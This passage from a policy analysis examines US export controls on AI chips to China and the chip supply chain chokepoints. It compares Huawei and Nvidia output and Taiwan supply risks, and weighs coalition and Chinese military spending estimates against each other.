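A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can rent them in another country. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed this if the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not put the chips to a forbidden use. However, a company headquartered in China needed a license to buy the chips for a foreign subsidiary. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in May 2026 that this requirement had applied since 2023, wherever the company operated, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains. The statement followed doubts about whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to get Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without a license, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters.

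The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips to China. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there.

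The threshold is low. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 1 percent of the Horinger site. Operators cannot avoid it by dividing the work among linked data centers, because the rule counts those as one.

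Data centers that already rent more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one risk losing access to American chips. The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

How much this will reduce China's usable compute is uncertain, partly because the amount Chinese companies rent abroad is also uncertain. Data center operators may find it hard to tell who is behind a customer, and smugglers have already used front companies to hide the buyers of physical chips. The rule could also change, since BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, describes American policy as divided between strict enforcement and trading concessions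 with Beijing, and predicts an outcome between the two.

Chinese AI can also spread on American chips that no Chinese company rents. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American-built infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so a cloud company in Germany or Brazil can run them for its customers. The new rule presumably does not prevent this, because no Chinese company receives the compute. A chip shortage therefore limits China's ability to train models and to serve users itself more than it limits the spread of Chinese models already released.

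### Growth and electricity

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the world's total AI compute has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Growth has since slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the compute sold each quarter has increased by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the latest annual growth of the total at 2.6 times. The capacity to run AI agents grew by 4.6 times over the same year. Newer chips have better memory and faster connections, which matter more for running agents than the H100-equivalent measure reflects. China has limited access to the newest chips, so it has probably gained less from these improvements.

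If the world's AI computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, a country must add 1.6 times its own compute every year to keep its share. China had nearly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips, so it would have to add about 3 million in 2026 to keep pace. Chinese companies' share of the total had been falling before then, and Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's.

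Imports could make up part of the shortfall. In January 2026 the United States began considering licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 but more memory. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the licensing rule could permit sales of up to a million chips, about a third of what China would need to keep its share. Sales of three million would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations.

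Beijing also restricts these imports, so American permission alone is not enough. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. These chips would add nearly a third to the computing power China had at the end of 2025. China's position could therefore improve quickly if both governments changed their policies, even without any advance in Chinese chip-making.

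China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Chinese chips use more power for the same computing. Horinger needs 170 megawatts for its computing equipment alone, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch's 2025 projection for Colossus 2 is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including overheads such as cooling. If Horinger is typical of sites with Huawei chips, China needs about twice as much power for the same rated compute, which roughly cancels its advantage in generation.

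For now, this inefficiency hardly limits China. Even at Horinger's rate, all the compute China had at the end of 2025 would need only about 4 gigawatts, not much more than the single site planned in South Korea. Power is more likely to slow the United States, which is installing many more chips on a grid half the size of China's. China's larger supply would matter most if it obtained millions more chips, because it could probably power them sooner than the United States could.

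## The chip supply chain

Most of the coalition's AI chips are in the United States, but American companies could not make them without partners in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. At some stages of production, one to three companies supply nearly the whole world. These stages are chokepoints, because the suppliers can cut others off. The coalition controls most of the chokepoints in AI chip-making, so it could slow Chinese AI even if China had the better models.

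### From design to data center

Nvidia designs its B300 chip in California, using software that lays out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processor. It coats a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical and shines the circuit pattern onto it, a step called lithography. It uses other machines to etch the pattern, add layers and look for defects. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it.

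TSMC cuts the finished wafer into pieces called dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States stack memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the packaging step, TSMC mounts two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM side by side on a base with thousands of tiny connections. Manufacturers then build the chips into servers for data centers.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Approximate world share | China's best capability |
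|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA (United States) | Over 85% | Its own software, not yet good enough for Huawei's most ambitious designs |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | 90% of data-center graphics chips | Huawei's Ascend 950, about half as fast as an H100 |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% of EUV machines | No EUV machine likely until after 2030 |
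| Other tools and materials | Tokyo Electron, Shin-Etsu (Japan); Applied Materials, Lam Research (United States) | Japan: 88% of wafer-coating machines, 53% of wafers | Naura, Hwatsing and SiCarrier make substitutes for some tools |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% of the most advanced processors | SMIC, with half of TSMC's transistor density |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) | 99% together | CXMT, two generations behind |
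| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all advanced AI chips | JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, with decades of experience |

Most of these shares date from 2025 or early 2026. The HBM share is inferred from Epoch AI's estimates of how much memory Nvidia and Huawei will obtain in 2026.

The United States can stop Nvidia from selling finished chips to China. To stop China from making its own, the United States also needs the Netherlands to withhold lithography machines, Japan to withhold other chipmaking tools, South Korea to withhold memory and Taiwan to turn away Chinese orders. None of these partners owns much AI compute. India and most of Europe, which account for much of the coalition's GDP, hardly appear in the table.

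### One supplier of EUV machines, three of memory

Withholding a technology from China works only if every country that could supply it takes part. For EUV machines, the only such country is the Netherlands, whose government has never let ASML ship one to China. Without EUV, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, probably cannot get beyond a 5-nanometer-class process this decade, according to Venkat Somala's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2026). A smaller number means a denser chip. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, while the TSMC process that Nvidia's next generation of chips will use fits 224 million.

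The lithography controls leave a gap for ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These draw coarser lines than EUV machines, but a chipmaker can print finer ones by exposing the same layer several times. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that one DUV machine, the NXT:1980, can make 7-nanometer-class chips and that China can buy it, even for some of SMIC's factories. Repeated exposure is slow and expensive, but Beijing can subsidize the cost. Withholding EUV machines has therefore limited the density of Chinese chips without stopping China from making AI chips.

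Samsung's HBM sales to China show how much one seller can weaken export controls. The United States announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and they took full effect on December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold China 7 million stacks in the month between. China obtained 13 million foreign stacks in all, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Samsung's sales in that one month could therefore equip more than 850,000 chips, more than Huawei made in all of 2025. China's main memory maker, CXMT, would have needed more than three years to make as many stacks at the rate Patel and colleagues expected for 2026.

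Samsung had a particular reason to sell high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, because it had failed to win orders from Western designers of AI chips. The supplier with the fewest other customers is thus the most likely to sell to China. HBM is now scarce and Nvidia buys it from all three suppliers, so Samsung gives up less by refusing Chinese orders than it did in 2024. If the shortage ended, Samsung would probably be tempted again.

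A supplier can also undo the controls by accident. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames TSMC for failing to do basic checks on a customer. Huawei had used another company to buy about $500 million of wafers from TSMC, which Patel and colleagues estimate contained more than 2.9 million processor dies. Those dies sustained Huawei's AI chip production through 2024 and 2025, while SMIC was still learning to make its own dies.

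### How much compute Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also nearly seven times as powerful on average, so Huawei's output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The top of Epoch's range is 6 percent. Even with other Chinese companies, which add perhaps a quarter to Huawei's figure, China would make about a third of the 3 million H100-equivalents it needs in 2026 to keep its share of the world's compute.

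About a third of Huawei's 1.5 million chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Half use slower memory that China makes itself, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

Epoch forecasts that Huawei's output in 2028 will be about 1 percent of Nvidia's, counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM. Counted the same way, the figure for 2026 is only about 0.5 percent, so Epoch expects the ratio to double. The 4 percent figure is not comparable because it is not limited to those chips. The forecast multiplies Nvidia's advantage in memory supply by its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory.

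| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| **Total compute** | **About 200 times** | **About 100 times** |

The figures in the first row shrink because CXMT is rapidly expanding. In Epoch's model, CXMT uses 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. The figures in the second row grow because Nvidia can use TSMC's newer processes, while SMIC's next process will increase density by only about 20 percent. Huawei will have to get most of its planned improvement from larger dies or more dies in each package.

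Larger dies are harder to make because they are more likely to contain a defect, and one defect can ruin a whole die. If 70 percent of Huawei's phone processors are usable, the same defect rate would leave only about 12 percent of the largest AI dies usable. A phone that Huawei launched within a year of the 2022 controls showed that SMIC could make 7-nanometer-class chips. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) cites the phone as evidence that the controls failed, but making big AI processors in large numbers is much harder.

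Patel and colleagues are more optimistic than Epoch about the supply of Chinese processors. They calculated in 2025 that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave them all its advanced production lines. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM. Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, so 5 million would equal roughly 13 percent of Nvidia's output this year. By that estimate, the memory shortage reduces Huawei's potential output by about two-thirds.

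Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it got more foreign HBM. Epoch now estimates that production will nearly double. Huawei had more foreign HBM left than they had assumed, and it designed a version of the Ascend 950 that needs none. With that version, Huawei can partly work around the HBM chokepoint, though the chip's slower memory makes it less useful for generating long answers.

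Forecasts for 2030 differ more. Epoch calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year if China's memory makers expanded much faster than analysts expect. That would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Huawei plans to stack processor dies from 2030, which would help it get around SMIC's density limit, but Nvidia plans to do so in 2028 with denser dies.

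Counting memory speed instead of processing speed raises Huawei's 2028 figure from 1 percent of Nvidia's output to about 3 percent. Huawei is also good at connecting many weak chips into one large system, though it has not published the figures needed to judge how well its biggest systems work. In late 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations reached conclusions similar to Epoch's, though it assumed Huawei would make more chips. It projected Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

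### Dutch, Japanese and South Korean controls

Under American pressure, the Netherlands began withholding EUV machines from China in 2019. The United States introduced its own broad controls on chip-making tools in October 2022, then persuaded the two main foreign suppliers, Japan and the Netherlands, to follow. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's better DUV machines that September. A year later the Dutch extended the requirement to older models, including the NXT:1980.

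Since then, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have not updated their export controls at the same time. In December 2024 Washington added 140 companies to its trade blacklist (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*). It usually exempts Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from such rules and expects their governments to issue their own. Patel and colleagues found that those governments often took six months to match a new American control, or never did. In the meantime, Chinese companies rushed to order years' worth of equipment, and Japanese firms charged them extra for fast delivery.

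In September 2026 American and allied export controls still did not match. Making HBM requires machines that etch deep holes through silicon for the wires that connect the stacked dies. Epoch reports that American rules restrict Lam Research's sales of these machines to China, but no rules restrict Tokyo Electron's. There are also no controls on the machines that bond one die to another. The Dutch company Besi leads in one type, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Huawei's plan to stack processors depends on this kind of equipment.

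South Korea's part in the controls has depended mostly on American law. Under its foreign direct product rule, Washington claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, so the HBM rule covers South Korean memory. Washington can therefore restrict South Korean exports without waiting for Seoul, though Patel and colleagues argue that enforcement still needs South Korean help. The foreign direct product rule has also applied to Taiwan's factories. In November 2026 Washington made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, according to Rhodium Group.

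The partners whose cooperation the United States needs have a financial reason to lag behind its export controls. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, models a case in which American chip companies lose all their sales to China and Washington does not apply its rules to foreign goods. In the first year, South Korean companies could gain $21 billion of the lost sales, EU companies $15 billion, Taiwanese companies $14 billion and Japanese companies $12 billion. Together, that is about four-fifths of the lost sales. Chinese companies would gain $9 billion.

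Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. Klement describes a European Commission study that found American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 percent and suppliers elsewhere made up the difference. Most of that trade was in ordinary chips and equipment, so the study is weak evidence about the most advanced technology, which has fewer alternative suppliers. Some alternative suppliers are outside the coalition. VAT Group in Switzerland, for example, makes vacuum parts for chip-making machines and can sell them to China.

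### Nvidia's sales to China

Washington has also loosened its own controls. In October 2022 it banned sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. Nvidia responded with weaker chips for the Chinese market. The Trump administration banned one of these, the H20, in April 2025 but allowed it again that summer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were necessary to get China to resume shipping critical materials.

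On December 8, 2025, the administration announced that it would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Huawei does not plan to release a chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027. The January 2026 licensing rule could permit sales of a million H200s, which would exceed Huawei's entire output for the year.

The H200 also contains a type of HBM that American rules forbid anyone to sell to China separately. In this case American policy would be the weakest part of the allied export controls, and South Korean officials could fairly ask why their companies must turn away Chinese customers when Nvidia may sell them the same memory inside a finished chip.

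One argument for selling China chips but not the machines that make them is that a chip adds a fixed amount of compute and soon becomes outdated, while a lithography machine can produce chips for many years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would push China toward self-reliance, and *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that reached a similar conclusion. But Beijing limits H200 imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so offering more American chips may not make China any more dependent on them.

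Rhodium Group modeled how two American policies would affect the ratio of compute in the United States to the compute that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad.

| US compute as a multiple of China's in 2030 | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Washington trades access to compute for concessions | 5 | 3 |
| Washington strictly limits sales, smuggling and rental | 17 | 5 |

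Strict limits on sales of American chips to China more than triple the ratio if China cannot make many chips of its own, but raise it much less if it can. Washington's restrictions on Nvidia therefore work best when the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also withhold chipmaking tools and memory chips from China.

### Taiwan and the risk of a supply shock

China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States, according to *China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US* (2026), by Daniel Carey of Epoch AI. Carey used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to model a disruption in Taiwan and a breakdown in trade between the two sides.

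The tables include chips that customs records don't count as chips because they arrive inside other goods. A Taiwanese chip may enter a circuit board in one country and reach the United States inside a car from another. AEI, an American think tank, estimates that the United States used $156 billion worth of chips in 2024, made $68 billion worth and directly imported $40 billion worth. The remaining $50 billion or so arrived inside other goods.

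China's larger exposure probably reflects its huge electronics industry. The country imports $424 billion of chips a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Shielding China's $424 Billion Microchip Lifeline with Controlled Supply Chain* (2026), and exports many of them in phones and computers.

Other estimates also show China losing more than the United States, but by a smaller margin. A forecast published by Insurance Journal (2026) predicts that a war over Taiwan would cut China's GDP by 11 percent in the first year and American GDP by 6.6 percent. A confidential industry study from 2022, described in Ground News' *Secret Report Warned Taiwan Chip Loss Would Rival Great Depression*, estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut China's output by 16 percent and America's by 11 percent. China's percentage loss is about 1.7 times America's in the first estimate and 1.5 times in the second. The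 war forecast also includes lost trade and shipping, so it measures more than dependence on chips.

American chipmakers depend on China too. Liang and Wang (2026) report in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* that these chipmakers buy 95 percent of their equipment and materials from American, European and Japanese companies, but that only 68 percent is made in the United States, Europe and Japan. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, puts the share from China at just over 5 percent, but that includes some materials with few other sources, such as rare earths.

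The coalition's supply of AI chips is much more exposed to a war over Taiwan than China's is. As of 2022, Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity to make the most complex processors, and the United States had none (ITIF 2025). TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its production is still in Taiwan. Huawei increasingly relies on factories in mainland China, partly because export controls have cut it off from TSMC. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would therefore disrupt Chinese chip production less. A blockade could still interrupt China's supplies, however. Lawfare, an American legal and policy site, points out that the controls also give China less reason to spare factories in Taiwan that no longer supply it.

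If Taiwan's factories were destroyed, the coalition would still have its existing chips. The five largest American owners had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while China had nearly 2 million. Huawei would need about 16 years to close that gap at its 2026 rate of production, but little more than a year at the rate in Epoch's optimistic forecast for 2030. The coalition could therefore keep its lead in compute for a few years without Taiwan's factories, but it would have to build replacements in that time.

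## Military spending

If China attacked Taiwan, or used an AI lead to threaten its neighbors, the coalition would need armed forces as well as chips. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the most widely used figures for national military spending. It counts pay, pensions, weapons, operations, military research and aid to other countries' forces, but not veterans' benefits.

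### SIPRI's totals for 2025

The table adds up the figures from SIPRI (2026), which uses market exchange rates.

| Military spending in 2025 | Billions of dollars | Multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | **336** | **1.0** |
| United States | 954 | 2.8 |
| Japan | 62.2 | 0.2 |
| South Korea | 47.8 | 0.1 |
| Australia | 35.3 | 0.1 |
| **Pacific group** | **1,099** | **3.3** |
| European NATO members | 559 | 1.7 |
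| Canada | 37.5 | 0.1 |
| **Treaty allies** | **1,696** | **5.0** |
| India | 92.1 | 0.3 |
| Taiwan | 18.2 | 0.1 |
| **Broad coalition** | **1,806** | **5.4** |

SIPRI counts Turkey with the Middle East, so the European figure leaves out Turkey's $30 billion. The table also omits Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, which spend little. Including all five countries would raise the broad coalition's multiple to about 5.5.

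The United States accounts for 53 percent of the broad coalition's military spending, compared with about 40 percent of its GDP at market exchange rates and more than 80 percent of its AI compute. The other members together spend 2.5 times as much as China, but two-thirds of that money is European. Japan, South Korea and Australia together spend $145 billion, 43 percent of China's total. Adding India and Taiwan raises the total to only 76 percent of China's. China spent more in 2025 than the next 22 Indo-Pacific countries combined, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

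American military spending fell from 3.2 times China's in 2024 to 2.8 times in 2025, mainly because Washington approved no new financial military aid for Ukraine. SIPRI expects the fall to be brief (*Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge*, 2026). Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, and President Trump has asked for about $1.5 trillion for 2027. China announced a 7 percent increase for 2026.

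China could also afford to spend much more on its military. It spends 1.7 percent of GDP, compared with 3.1 percent for the United States. If China spent the same share as the United States, its budget would be about $610 billion, and the ratio of the broad coalition's spending to China's would fall to 2.9.

### Why Doshi says only "more than twice"

Doshi says the coalition spends more than twice as much on its militaries as China does, although SIPRI's figures put the ratio above five to one. He said in the ChinaTalk interview that his claim holds even for high, non-public estimates of Chinese spending. Published estimates range from SIPRI's $336 billion to more than $700 billion.

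All of these estimates start from China's official budget, which was about $247 billion in 2025 and leaves out much military spending. SIPRI adds five items: the coast guard, the People's Armed Police, payments to retired and demobilized soldiers, extra military research and extra construction (Modern Diplomacy, *China's military modernization is a threat to global security*, 2021). SIPRI adopted this method in 2021, when *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (Tian and Su, 2021) lowered SIPRI's figure for 2019 by $21 billion.

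Other estimates at market exchange rates are similar. CSIS reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, puts China's 2025 spending at $341 billion. The Pentagon thinks actual spending may be 32 to 63 percent above the official budget, and SIPRI's estimate is 36 percent above it. The larger disagreement is over how to adjust for China's lower prices.

Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024), in *Estimating China’s Defense Spending*, use a different conversion rate for each kind of spending. They first add much the same missing items as SIPRI, which gives $333 billion for 2024 at market rates. Then they adjust for prices:

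- For personnel, they combine consumer prices with military pay. A new sergeant earns about $2,730 a month in the US Army and the equivalent of $1,014 in China's, so a dollar of pay goes 2.7 times as far in China.
- For operations and training, they use market rates for fuel and lower Chinese prices for ammunition, maintenance and supplies.
- For equipment, they use World Bank surveys, which found that machinery costs more in China than the exchange rate suggests. China imports many advanced parts and machine tools, and developing its own versions is expensive.

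The result is $471 billion, about 1.4 times the figure at market rates. Newer price data raises it by only $3 billion.

*China's Hidden Military Spending*, by Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, estimates that China spent $711 billion on its military in 2022, when its official budget was $229 billion. Eaglen divides the official budget into personnel, training and equipment and adjusts each part for China's lower prices, which raises the total to $549 billion. She then adds $162 billion for items outside the budget, including space programs and arms imports.

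Nearly half of the difference between $229 billion and $711 billion comes from pay. Eaglen multiplies personnel spending by 4.31, a factor based on average government wages in the two countries, according to Business Insider's *China's true military spending in 2022 was likely worth $711 billion* (2024). The sergeants' pay suggests a factor of 2.7, which would cut her total to about $600 billion. Her total for China also includes the coast guard and military retirement payments, while the $742 billion Pentagon budget she compares it with excludes the US Coast Guard and veterans' benefits.

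The next table divides the coalition's 2025 spending by each estimate.

| Spending as a multiple of China's | SIPRI: $336 billion (2025) | Fravel and colleagues: $471 billion (2024) | Eaglen: $711 billion (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific group | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Broad coalition | 5.4 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Broad coalition without the United States | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Japan, South Korea and Australia | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

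The last two columns overstate the coalition's advantage because they compare its 2025 spending with Chinese figures from earlier years. If China's spending has grown by 7 percent a year since 2022, Eaglen's estimate would rise to about $870 billion for 2025, and the broad coalition would be spending 2.1 times as much as China. Doshi's "more than twice" is therefore a cautious claim that would hold even under the highest published estimate.

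The table understates the coalition's advantage in two other ways. It adjusts for low prices in China but not in India, Poland or Taiwan. It also leaves out American veterans' benefits, while its estimate for China includes them. Fravel and colleagues, who made that estimate, put comparable American spending at $1,229 billion or more, 2.6 times China's. Using their figure for the United States raises the broad coalition's spending from 3.8 to 4.4 times China's.

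Fravel and colleagues make the better case because they count the same things on both sides and check the result against actual weapons. A country that spent nearly $700 billion a year should have more modern fighters, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than China has. The weakest part of their estimate is the equipment rate, which comes from civilian machinery and may not suit a country that builds so many warships. But even if Chinese equipment were as cheap as Eaglen assumes, their total would be only about $550 billion, and the broad coalition would outspend China by more than three to one.

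### Forces that could not all fight in one place

The coalition could not send all the forces it pays for to the Pacific. European NATO members supply almost a third of the broad coalition's spending, but they have to deter Russia, which spends about $190 billion and is fighting a war on their border. O'Brien thinks European states have little they could deploy to the Pacific and would be unlikely to spare it while Russia threatened them. The broad coalition spends 5.4 times as much as China, but 3.4 times as much as China and Russia combined.

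North Korea could tie down South Korean and Japanese forces in the same way. O'Brien argues that even without a ground attack, a missile campaign or just the threat of one might be enough. South Korea already devotes much of its new spending to countering North Korean missiles and nuclear weapons.

India has long land borders with both China and Pakistan, and it fought Pakistan in May 2025. That conflict pushed India's spending on military aircraft 50 percent above the original budget. Indian troops in the Himalayas force China to keep troops there too, which helps the coalition, but the Indian troops could do little to defend Taiwan.

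The United States also has military commitments in Europe and the Middle East, while China can concentrate on its own region. *Costs of Militarized Rivalry with China* (2026), from Brown University's Costs of War project, attributes about 30 percent of American defense spending between 2012 and 2024 to rivalry with China. That comes to about $260 billion a year, less than China's entire military budget today. In a war, the United States could move forces from other regions, but they would take time to arrive and their departure would leave other allies exposed.

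If the United States could commit half of its forces to a war over Taiwan, while Japan, Australia and Taiwan committed all of theirs and no other country took part, the coalition's forces would represent $593 billion of yearly spending. That is 1.8 times SIPRI's figure for China and 1.3 times the estimate by Fravel and colleagues, but only 0.8 times Eaglen's. The comparison is pessimistic because China would also have to keep some forces at home and on its other borders. Even so, a coalition that outspends China five to one in total might have less than a two-to-one advantage where the fighting took place.

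### What budgets leave out

A yearly budget does not show what weapons a country already has. The American arsenal reflects decades of high spending, whereas China spent only $86 billion in 2006, after adjusting for inflation. China has caught up faster in some weapons than in others. Doshi notes that China has the world's largest navy and the largest stockpile of conventional cruise and ballistic missiles. Its navy is the largest by number of ships, but Fravel and colleagues point out that the American fleet is heavier and has more carriers and nuclear submarines.

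A military budget also does not show when weapons will arrive. In 2025 the United States allocated $23.8 billion to two classes of submarine, more than Taiwan spent on its entire military. That money will add little to American strength until shipyards finish the boats. China spent 42 percent of its military budget on equipment in 2024, up from about a third in the mid-2000s, and its shipyards have far more capacity than American ones.

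In a long war, how quickly each side replaces its losses could matter more than the size of either budget. In war games of a conflict with China, American forces have run out of some long-range missiles after about a week. More money would not refill the stocks quickly unless factories already had the workers, parts and machines to expand. The same sum also buys very different amounts of force depending on the weapon, as the use of cheap drones in Ukraine has shown, and AI could again change how much force each weapon provides for its price.

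### Why small allies spend too little

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) predicted that an alliance would spend too little on defense and that its larger members would pay more than their share. A force that deters an attacker protects every ally, no matter who pays for it, but each government weighs the cost of a larger force only against the benefit to its own country.

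Suppose two allies can buy units of defense for $10 billion each. One is twice as large as the other and has twice as much to protect. Each additional unit is worth less than the one before.

| Value in billions of dollars | To the larger country | To the smaller country | To both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Second unit | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Third unit | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Fourth unit | 8 | 4 | 12 |
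| Fifth unit | 4 | 2 | 6 |

On its own, the smaller country would buy one unit. In an alliance, the larger country, which has two-thirds of the alliance's wealth, buys three, because even the third is worth more to it than the $10 billion price. A fourth unit would be worth only $4 billion to the smaller country, so it buys none and the larger country pays the whole bill. The two countries should buy the fourth unit, which is worth $12 billion to them together, but neither will pay for it alone.

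If the larger country in the example withdrew, the smaller one would start paying, but it would buy one unit instead of three. By this logic, American allies would replace only part of any protection they lost.

Some of the 2025 figures fit the theory. The United States spent 3.1 percent of its GDP on its military, while Italy spent 1.9 percent, Canada 1.6 and Japan 1.4. But Poland spent 4.5 percent, Latvia 3.6, and Norway and Denmark 3.3 each. All four have much smaller economies than the United States but are close to Russia, so danger seems to explain their spending better than economic size does.

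Critics of the theory argue, according to E-International Relations, that armed forces serve their own country's purposes as well as the alliance's. A Polish tank brigade protects Poland before it protects Spain, so Poland has good reason to pay for it. The critics add that large members gain influence from their military strength, and that countries with big arms industries get some of the money back. The United States may therefore pay a large share partly because it benefits more.

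The theory can also explain much of the recent rise in European spending. In 2025 the European members of NATO increased their spending faster than in any year since 1953. After inflation, Germany's rose by 24 percent, Norway's by 49 and Spain's by 50. SIPRI attributes the increase to the war in Ukraine, doubts about American protection and pressure from Washington. In the two-country example, greater danger would make each unit of defense worth more, and a less reliable protector would mean the smaller country had to buy more for itself. The increase shows that free riding depends on how safe the smaller allies feel.

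Only some of the partners in Asia and the Pacific raised military spending faster than China in 2025. Japan's spending rose by 9.7 percent and Taiwan's by 14 percent, compared with 7.4 percent for China, but South Korea's rose by only 2.6 percent and Australia's by 3 percent. Taiwan faces the greatest danger of any coalition member but spent just 2.1 percent of its GDP on defense. Its government has since proposed a defense budget of more than $35 billion for 2027 and promised to reach 5 percent of GDP by 2030, though defense spending remains contentious in Taiwan.

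NATO's members agreed in June 2025 to spend 5 percent of GDP on defense and security by 2035, including at least 3.5 percent of GDP on their armed forces. The rest can go to loosely defined security projects, and Italy reportedly tried to count a bridge to Sicily. If the European members in SIPRI's total had met the 3.5 percent target in 2025, they would have spent about $280 billion more, over four-fifths of SIPRI's estimate of China's entire military budget. Most of that money would pay for defense against Russia, but it could allow the United States to move forces from Europe to the Pacific.

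Japan could add less money, but where the coalition is weakest. Washington wants Japan to spend 3.5 percent of GDP too. That would add nearly $90 billion and raise the combined spending of Japan, South Korea and Australia from 43 to 70 percent of China's. Japan's defense ministry has asked for a record budget of about $56 billion for 2027, far below that level. The theory predicts that if Congress grants Trump's $1.5 trillion request for the same year, Japan and other allies will feel safer and have less reason to spend more.

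## How large a Chinese AI lead the coalition could offset

The coalition has more compute, economic output and military spending than China. How much these advantages could offset a Chinese AI lead depends on the kind of lead, its length and how fast AI is improving, since a six-month lead matters more when AI improves more in six months.

### The present gap

By most measures, China's best models are three to eight months behind the best American ones. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch combines the results of many standard tests into one score for each model.

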